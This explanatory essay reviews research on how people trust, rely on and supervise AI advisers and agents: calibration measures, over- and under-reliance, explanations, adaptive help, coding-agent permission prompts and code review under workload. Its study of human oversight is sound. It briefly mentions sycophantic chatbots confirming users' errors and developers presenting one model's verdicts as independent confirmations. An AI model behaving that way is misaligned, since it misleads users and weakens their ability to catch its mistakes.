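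If warmth means alignment, even someone who cares only about results can sensibly prefer it to competence. Suppose an agent's value to a user is its skill multiplied by its alignment, where alignment runs from 1 (it works entirely for her) to −1 (it works entirely against her). An insurance adviser with a skill of 0.5 and an alignment of 1 has a value of 0.5 to her. One with a skill of 0.9 that slightly favours the insurer, with an alignment of −0.2, has a value of −0.18, and more skill would lower that value further.

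The first two Coins experiments fit this reasoning. Participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one, presumably because a selfish agent that plays badly takes fewer of their coins. However, the reasoning does not fully explain the third experiment. Unlike in the standard version, participants earned two points whenever the agent collected a coin of its own colour. A more skilful prosocial agent could therefore earn them more, yet rated competence still made no detectable difference.

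Zohar Gilad also explained the insurance result by whose interests the system serves, commenting in American Technion Society's *High-Tech Future* that "Users wish to know who the system is accountable to". Participants who chose the system built for people like them had been told whom it served. The tenant usually has to guess whom her chatbot serves, and a sympathetic tone gives her little evidence. The preference for warmth in these studies therefore does not show that people would choose a friendly chatbot over an accurate one.

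### Why effect sizes do not settle the ranking

An effect size depends partly on how much the researchers varied the trait. In Tsumura and Yamada's experiment, the robot's successes and failures affected trust far more than its emotional reactions did. But its accuracy varied between perfect and zero, while its emotional reactions barely changed how empathic it seemed.

Kadambi and colleagues made a fairer comparison in this respect, because their instructions changed perceived competence and perceived warmth by nearly the same amount, 3.0 and 2.8 points. Even so, warmth could add more to trust than competence with different versions of the chatbot. If one chatbot seemed 2.8 points warmer than another but only a quarter of a point more competent, then by the formula above, warmth would add about 0.3 points to trust and competence about 0.2. A casual user could easily see two popular chatbots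 as this similar in competence.

The Coins experiments were unbalanced in the other direction. In the first, whether an agent was selfish or prosocial accounted for about 48% of the variation in its warmth ratings, but whether it was steady or clumsy accounted for only about 6% of the variation in its competence ratings. The imbalance was smaller in the third experiment (about 26% and 11%), but it still made an effect of competence harder to detect.

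Converting results into correlations or standard deviations does not remove the problem. If each extra point of a trait adds *b* points of trust, the correlation between them is:

*r* = *b* × (spread of the trait) / (spread of trust)

Doubling the spread of a trait raises its correlation with trust, even if each point of the trait affects trust as much as before. A meta-analysis averages over whatever spreads the original researchers chose.

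Ratings and choices also measure different things. Kadambi and colleagues asked people how much they trusted each chatbot, and someone can rate both a warm chatbot and a competent one highly without choosing between them. The insurance studies made people choose which system to use, but that is different from deciding whether to believe its advice. Hancock and colleagues found that researchers had measured trust in robots almost entirely with ratings, usually once, after the interaction, so their averages may not hold for reliance. In an experiment by Kulms and Kopp that Alipour and colleagues describe, reliance depended mainly on the quality of the advice.

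The weight of each factor also depends on the task. A chatbot answering a biology question has no obvious reason to work against a student, so the student mainly has to judge its competence. In Coins, the other player can take the participant's points, so the participant has to judge its intentions too. When a user wants comfort, empathy is part of competence, so comparing the two makes less sense.

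Kadambi and colleagues found that average trust was about the same for personal topics as for factual ones. Warmth could still have affected trust more in the personal conversations, if warm chatbots gained as much trust as cold ones lost. Only 16 people in the warmth and competence group discussed relationships, too few to tell whether it did.

Finally, competence can affect trust only if people can perceive it. The researchers instructed the least competent chatbot to show its incompetence, and participants noticed. But an ordinary chatbot's fluency can hide its lack of knowledge, and Jones and colleagues' participants followed a good adviser no more than a bad one when they received no feedback. For users without feedback, actual competence may barely affect trust, even if apparent competence affects it greatly.

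### What a fair test would need

None of these studies varied expressed empathy, track record and demonstrated capability together, though some cover part of this comparison. *The impact of competence and warmth on reactions to human and AI interviewers*, by Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, varied warmth and competence for both kinds of interviewer, but its 1,067 participants only read about the interviews. *Social perception in human-AI teams* uses both imagined teammates and real laboratory teams, but it also focuses on warmth and competence and does not treat track record separately.

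A fuller experiment could give each participant an adviser that was either empathic or neutral, had answered either nine or six of ten practice questions correctly, and had either a high or a modest score on a relevant test. Participants would see the correct answers to the practice questions so that they could learn the adviser's record. Combining the three differences makes eight groups. Because every participant contributes to all three comparisons, about 800 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in each. Testing whether one kind of evidence changes the weight of another would take considerably more people.

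The differences between advisers should resemble those between agents people use, and the researchers should check how large they seem to participants. Comparing a superb adviser with a hopeless one would exaggerate the importance of competence. The researchers should also tell participants whom each adviser works for, or vary this separately, so that participants do not have to infer it from a sympathetic tone.

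Participants would then face new questions with enough money at stake to make a wrong answer costly. For each, they could accept the adviser's answer, reject it or pay a small fee to check it. They would also rate their trust, so that the researchers could compare these ratings with their choices. Some groups should work on factual questions and others on personal problems, and some should get no feedback on the practice questions.

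The researchers could then express all three kinds of evidence in the same unit. If people followed an empathic adviser with seven right answers out of ten as often as a neutral one with eight, empathy would be worth one right answer in ten. The same calculation would give the worth of a high test score. This would show how much worse a record empathy could make up for, which a comparison of correlations does not.

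## Over-reliance and under-reliance, and what reduces them

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Anything that only makes people accept more of the agent's answers will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. To reduce both, people have to get better at telling the agent's right answers from its wrong ones.

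### What calibration means

Calibration means matching reliance to reliability, but that doesn't mean people should follow an agent 80% of the time if it is right 80% of the time. Suppose the tenant asks her chatbot yes-or-no questions about her lease. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, she is right 60% of the time on her own, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If she always follows it, she will be right 80% of the time. If she follows it on a random 80% of questions and answers the rest herself, she will be right only 76% of the time (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60%).

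A more exact definition considers each answer separately. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's answer is right, given everything the person can observe, and *q* the chance that the person's own answer is right. When all mistakes are equally bad, reliance is calibrated if the person follows the agent exactly when *p* is greater than *q*. In the example, the chatbot is always more likely to be right, so the tenant should always follow it. If she learns that it confuses commercial leases with residential ones, *p* falls for the questions where that matters, and she may do better to keep her own answers to those.

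The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, not high trust or high agreement. A person who trusts an agent more will tend to accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Someone who always agrees with an agent can never do better than the agent, and the two may agree because both are wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) counts reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This is a demanding standard. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

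### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues compare people's answers before and after they see the AI's. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer / cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = own answers kept / cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

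Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions. In 40 of them, the person is wrong at first and the AI is right. The person switches to the AI's answer in 30 of the 40, so relative AI reliance is 0.75. In another 20, the person is right at first and the AI is wrong. The person keeps the right answer in 8 of the 20, so relative self-reliance is 0.40. This person under-relies on the AI in 25% of the cases where under-reliance is possible and over-relies on it in 60% of the cases where over-reliance is possible.

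Suppose the person and the AI agree on the other 40 questions and are right about 35 of them. Alone, the person would have got 55 questions right and the AI 75. Together they get 73 (35 + 30 + 8). The AI's advice helped the person get 18 more questions right, but always following it would have added another 2.

Adding the two measures shows whether someone can tell good advice from bad. A person who switches at random in 70% of disagreements will score about 0.70 and 0.30, for a total of about 1, and any other rate of random switching gives the same total. The person in the example scores 1.15, because they switched 75% of the time when the AI was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. A remedy needs to widen that 15-point gap. If it raises both switching rates equally, it makes the AI more persuasive but doesn't make the person better at judging its answers.

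### What the measures miss

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and another ten used an older one that compares only the AI's advice and the person's final answer. In the example, the person and the AI made the same mistake on five questions. The older approach counts all five as over-reliance because the person accepted wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because the person might have given the same answer without the AI. Excluding them is reasonable, but it leaves out the harm an agent does by confirming a mistake its user might otherwise have caught, as sycophantic chatbots often do.

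The measures also require an initial answer, which 20 of the 22 studies collected. In ordinary use, people often ask a chatbot before they have formed a view, and forming a view first may change how they treat its advice.

Most of the research also uses questions with one right answer and advice that people can only accept or reject. But a chatbot's work may be partly right, such as a report with a sound argument and two wrong figures. For tasks like this, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measured how much plausible false information planted in a chatbot's replies influenced the work people submitted.

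The measures count every error equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. They also capture little of how reliance changes over months of use. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to their expertise, so the results may not carry over to professionals.

### Following wrong answers

In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, people followed AI advice even when it contradicted clear evidence and harmed themselves and others. More recent experiments have measured how often people accept wrong answers from chatbots.

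In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 238 participants could consult a chatbot and 121 could not. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

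Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

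Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Nobody recorded what participants with the chatbot would have answered before they asked it, so we can't count how many it misled. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better guide to the harm, although those figures also include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

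An agent can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used was nearly always wrong about them.

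In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the AI reduced the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76. When the advice appeared automatically, without people asking for it, the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%. Schemmer and colleagues' measures would not capture this effect, because someone who starts with "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong.

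Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Chatbots can answer many questions about films, and the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Following the AI could therefore have been reasonable under the exact definition of calibration, given what participants could observe. Participants' confidence is harder to defend, since a fluent answer about the colour of a uniform is weak evidence that the colour is right.

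### Rejecting right answers

Under-reliance is also easy to find. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. About half saw only the verdict. When people in this group had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time.

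Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise bad advice. But the two measures add up to only 1.01, almost exactly what random switching would produce. Participants kept their own answers about 70% of the time whether or not the AI was right. Their caution did them little harm overall, because the researchers had selected reviews on which the AI, normally 86% accurate, was right only half the time, and participants were right 55% of the time by themselves.

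Under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable and showed them advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, that was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice but also 28% of the right advice. Because right advice was three times as common, rejecting the advice introduced more than twice as many errors as it corrected. Participants were right between 62% and 67% of the time, depending on how the researchers displayed the advice, so every group would have done better on average by always following the AI.

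Experts under-rely too. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors choose among four possible diagnoses for synthetic patients, with help from a simulated AI. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. When it was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise.

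These doctors were much better than the hotel-review participants at telling good advice from bad, probably because they knew the subject. Their more common error was to dismiss a correct second opinion. But the AI was slightly less accurate than the doctors, so the experiment doesn't show how experts treat a system that is clearly better than they are. Each group also had only 20 doctors.

### Stating uncertainty

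An agent that accurately states how likely each answer is to be right can help people judge which answers to accept. Srinivasan and Thomason also ran a science quiz with two options per question, in which a simulated AI stated a confidence between 50% and 95% and was right about as often as it claimed. Participants were right 67% of the time on their own. Someone who followed the AI whenever its confidence was above 67%, and otherwise kept their own answer, could expect to be right about 76% of the time, compared with about 73% for someone who always followed it.

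People do not necessarily use confidence figures this way. Everyone in these experiments saw the AI's confidence, yet participants were still more likely to switch to its answer when they had reported higher trust after the previous question. They included the doctors who rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low. Raees and Papangelis list displays of AI uncertainty among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, but they cite only one study of such displays. Steyvers and colleagues had more success by matching the wording of a model's explanations to its confidence.

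Stated confidence can also do harm if it is inaccurate. In another version of the quiz, the AI was right only 64% of the time and generally claimed more confidence than its accuracy justified. A user who followed its answers because of that stated confidence would over-rely on it.

A general warning, such as a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, is less useful because it is the same for every answer, so at best it makes people more cautious about all of them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it, but not the influence of its misinformation on their reasoning. Measuring only trust would have made the warning seem effective.

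### Explanations

If an agent explains its answers, people might be able to spot the ones based on bad reasons. Schemmer and colleagues tested this by highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict on each hotel review. Mishra and colleagues tested written explanations of the AI's advice about cars. They also tested showing one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications, alongside the overall verdict.

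| Task | What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
| Hotel reviews | Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |
| Used cars | Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| Used cars | Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

The hotel review figures cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so the figures for the two tasks are not comparable.

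For hotel reviews, the highlighted words reduced under-reliance and had no clear effect on over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants were not simply following the AI more often. The wider gap supports this conclusion, but the improvement in following right advice only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). They also did not test whether the gap widened by more than chance.

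For used cars, the fuller display made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions improved by about 5 percentage points, but only because the AI was usually right. If people had responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fuller display would have made their decisions worse.

Participants followed the AI more when the two separate verdicts agreed, although by design the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, displaying them did not change people's decisions. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign in ordinary use, so participants were probably applying a sensible habit where it did not work. But a developer could exploit that habit by displaying several verdicts from the same model as if each confirmed the others.

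Some explanations reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who started with a wrong answer were more likely to switch to the AI's correct one if its explanations included examples than if they only pointed to important features. But people who started with the right answer were somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points less likely to resist a wrong AI after seeing examples than after seeing no explanation.

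*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to help people rely on AI appropriately and have sometimes made the problem worse. Explanations seem more likely to help when people can use them to check the answer. If the tenant's chatbot says that the deadline is in section 12 of a housing law, she can look it up. An explanation that the chatbot considered several legal factors would give her more to read but no better way to find a mistake.

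### Answering first and slowing down

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. Designers can require users to answer first, or make them wait before they can accept the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improve appropriate reliance. Mishra and colleagues note the drawback that people have to put in more effort.

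Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough to prevent over-reliance or under-reliance. The people judging hotel reviews and the doctors all answered first, and they still made both kinds of error. Answering first might even encourage under-reliance, because people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. The hotel-review participants kept their own answers in about 70% of disagreements, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants, who did not have to answer first, followed most of the advice they asked for. The tasks are too different for this comparison to show much, since people who choose to consult a chatbot probably want its answer. A proper test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the same advice.

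Srinivasan and Thomason tested two ten-second delays in their science quiz. Participants whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait after seeing the AI's answer before they could make a final decision. This reduced the combined rate of over-reliance and under-reliance and improved accuracy. Participants whose trust was below 5 instead saw the message "AI is thinking..." before the answer appeared. This had no clear benefit and was misleading, because the AI was not doing any extra reasoning.

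People in a hurry are the least willing to accept delays and the least likely to catch an error. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than participants with no time limit.

### Help that adapts to trust

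A prompt that appears on every answer soon becomes easy to ignore, so designers might do better to intervene only when someone's trust seems misplaced. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a simple version of this. The AI added an explanation supporting its answer when a participant's trust fell below 5, and gave reasons its answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. For example, if trust was too high, it might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention symptoms that could point to something else.

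The researchers first tested each kind of help separately, with the doctors and the science quiz. Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31% when trust was low, and reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% when trust was high. In both cases the combined rate of the two errors also fell. Showing the same text on every question helped less, and the doctors made less accurate decisions when they saw supporting explanations every time.

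In a later experiment, 60 people took the science quiz with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. For half of them, the model adapted its help to their trust.

| Outcome | Ordinary help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right final decision when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

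Adaptive help may work partly by making people less likely to accept or reject all advice. Someone who rejects everything never over-relies but under-relies whenever the advice is right, so the two error rates add up to 100%. Someone who accepts everything has the same total. People with some ability to tell good advice from bad can use that ability only if they are willing to accept some answers and reject others. An explanation that makes a sceptic willing to consider the advice could therefore reduce the total even if it doesn't improve their judgement.

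The comparison is imperfect because adaptive help may have changed who reported low or high trust. A bigger obstacle is that adaptive help depends on measuring how much the user trusts the system. Participants rated their trust after every question, which few people would tolerate at work. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions, such as whether the AI had recently been right. These estimates correlated only moderately with what people reported and were poor at identifying moments of low or high trust.

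High trust can also be warranted. If an AI is right 99% of the time and its user 60% of the time, trust of 9 out of 10 is reasonable, and giving the user reasons for doubt could lead them to reject good advice. A better system would compare the user's trust with the AI's reliability on that kind of question, but the developer would need to know that reliability. A company could also misuse the method by adopting only the half that persuades sceptical customers, which would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

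### Incentives and feedback

People may check an agent's answers more carefully if mistakes cost them money. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost for "I don't know". Among those who could consult the AI, these payments and penalties raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%. They also asked for advice on slightly fewer of the six questions (4.9 instead of 5.4).

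But they declined only 2% of the questions. These figures imply that they lost about 6 cents per question on average, when they would have lost nothing by declining every question. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before each question. People with access to the AI then declined 8% of the questions, while people without it declined 41%. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, these experiments cannot show whether the incentives would also have made people reject good advice.

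In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants received a bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right, while the others received neither bonuses nor feedback. When participants consulted the chatbot, bonuses and feedback raised the share of its right answers they followed from 88% to 92% and cut the share of wrong answers they followed from 80% to 58%. Under-reliance and over-reliance both fell, and the gap between the two rates grew from about 8 points to 35.

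Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that feedback can help people distinguish a good adviser from a bad one. In the chatbot study, participants also had to distinguish right from wrong answers given by the same chatbot. They could not use its record to do this, because the researchers had varied its accuracy at random from puzzle to puzzle. They could learn from feedback only that its answers needed checking, and these puzzles are easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, together they cost $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle. Somebody who has forgotten the colour of a film team's uniform cannot check an answer this way.

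Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with bonuses, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. Even with money at stake and feedback after every puzzle, participants who consulted the chatbot still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. Feedback is also hard to provide outside a laboratory, because anyone who knew the right answer would not need the chatbot. An employer could give staff practice tasks with known answers before they use an agent for real work. That would probably help most if the tasks resembled the real ones and staff had the time and knowledge to check the agent's answers.

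## Handing tasks to agents and checking their work

An agent's mistake can do harm before anyone has seen it, whereas advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. So far, the tenant has only asked her chatbot for a date, which she could check before acting on it. Suppose she instead gives an agent access to her email and bank records and asks it to file the claim. The agent works out the deadline, fills in the form, attaches a bank statement and sends everything to the housing office. If it attached the wrong statement, she may find out only after the form has gone.

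The tenant has to decide what to delegate, which steps to approve and how much of the finished work to inspect. She might let the agent write the form but send it herself, or make the agent ask before it sends anything. She might read the whole form or only check the amount. The usual measures of reliance on advice don't fit here, because she has no answer of her own to compare with the agent's. Researchers count approvals, interruptions and reviews instead.

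How much she should check depends on what a check costs and what it saves. Let *f* be the chance that the work contains a serious mistake, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when:

*f* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of the agent's forms contain a serious mistake, a careful reading finds 80% of these mistakes, and a missed mistake would lose her a $1,500 deposit. Reading a form then saves her $24 on average. If only 0.1% of the forms contained a serious mistake, reading one would save her $1.20. She can therefore reasonably check a better agent less, as long as a mistake would not cost her more than before.

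### How success reduces checking

Engineers faced the problem of getting people to check a machine's work long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which people had gone from controlling a process to watching a machine control it. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a machine well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

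Researchers call it automation complacency when people check a machine too little because it has rarely failed. In a well-known example, the crew of the Royal Majesty let their ship drift off course for a day.

Success can also make people worse at checking. Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the machine fails. Operators who take over suddenly also lack a feel for what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to develop that feel. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people rarely have to step in. More than thirty years later, Strauch (2017), formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the problems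 she raised were still unresolved.

Permission prompts put users of coding agents in a similar position. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

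In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. The decline over a session may also partly reflect differences between people, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through fastest. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check. But even if ordinary developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

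Users approve plans less readily than single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans may need changes more often, but users probably also read them more carefully, since a plan appears once and approval prompts for commands may appear dozens of times.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose an agent has completed 100 tasks and its user has checked them all without finding a failure. If the agent's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *f*)^100. This is 37% for a failure rate of 1%, about 5% for a rate of 3% and 0.6% for a rate of 5%. By the usual convention, a record rules out any rate that would produce it less than 5% of the time, so this one is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three:

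highest compatible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tasks without a failure

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For short records, the rule gives a limit that is slightly too high. Ten tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

The limit is not the most likely failure rate. In the Beta model, a user who starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 and adds 1 for each success would put the chance of failure on the next task at about 1%. But the same assumptions give about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 100 tasks, so a user who stops checking at this point should expect to miss a failure fairly soon.

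The rule also works only if the next tasks resemble the earlier ones. Agents' abilities are uneven, so 100 error-free spreadsheets are weak evidence that an agent can handle a legal form. Users who gain confidence in an agent are likely to give it harder work, which makes its record less relevant just as they begin to depend on it. Developers also replace the underlying models every few months, and the new version may fail at different things.

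Finally, the user must have been able to notice a failure. If she inspected only ten of the 100 tasks, the limit rises to 26%. If she inspected all of them but would have noticed only half of any failures, it doubles to about 6%. If she checks 100 tasks carefully and then lets the agent do another 900 unchecked, the limit is still 3%, unless failures in the unchecked work would have come to light by themselves. The limit would be 0.3% if she had seen 1,000 successes, as she may feel she has.

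### Inspecting one task in ten

Many people who delegate a lot of work inspect only some of it. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and makes a serious mistake in 20 of them. A reviewer who inspects 100 at random and notices every mistake in them will, on average, find two and miss the other 18. She also has a 12% chance of finding none and concluding that the agent made no serious mistakes.

The table compares this with other ways of inspecting the same work.

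| What the reviewer does | Mistakes found | Mistakes that slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects all 1,000 tasks and notices 80% of mistakes | 16 | 4 |
| Inspects all 1,000 and notices 14%, about the rate of Anthropic's testers | 3 | 17 |
| Inspects a random 100 and notices every mistake | 2 | 18 |
| Inspects the riskiest 100, which contain half the mistakes, and notices every one | 10 | 10 |

Skimming all of an agent's work catches barely more mistakes than carefully inspecting a random tenth of it, and it leaves the reviewer believing she has checked everything. A random sample catches few mistakes but lets her estimate how common they are, so she can inspect more if she finds too many. Inspecting the riskiest tasks catches far more mistakes, if she can tell which tasks those are, but doesn't show how often the agent fails on the rest. A reviewer with time for 100 inspections might spend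 80 on risky tasks and 20 on a random selection.

### How users supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide some of the best field data on delegation, because their developers can analyse large numbers of real sessions. These agents are also heavily used; Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

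The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it seems. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so she has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, so experience may not have caused the whole difference.

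Users supervised complex work less closely than simple work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, which makes lighter supervision easier to defend. But an AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether its customers reviewed the work later.

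Developers say they trust AI much less than their use of it would suggest. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), only 6.6% said they trusted AI for many tasks, including important work decisions. The most common answer, at 48%, was that they trusted it when they could easily verify the output. Another 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks. Yet 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

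This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because people can use a tool they don't trust if they check everything it does. The survey doesn't show how often people who said they trust verifiable output actually verify it.

The 2025 survey showed a similar gap between use and trust. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of developers were using AI tools or planning to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. Stack Overflow describes a huge rise in trust between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the answer options had changed. A developer who said in 2025 that she distrusted AI could have said in 2026, without changing her mind, that she trusted it "for low-risk work tasks only".

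### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software teams usually check finished work through pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

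| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a human reviewed and commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer roughly doubled, though He and colleagues can confidently attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

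These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects, service failures and problems that make code harder to maintain. The number of reverts also rose, because their share held steady while the total grew. They estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

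Reviewers do not seem to have singled out AI-authored code for less scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments.

Workload explains the decline better. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. As Lee and See argued, workload can change how much people rely on a machine even if their trust in it stays the same.

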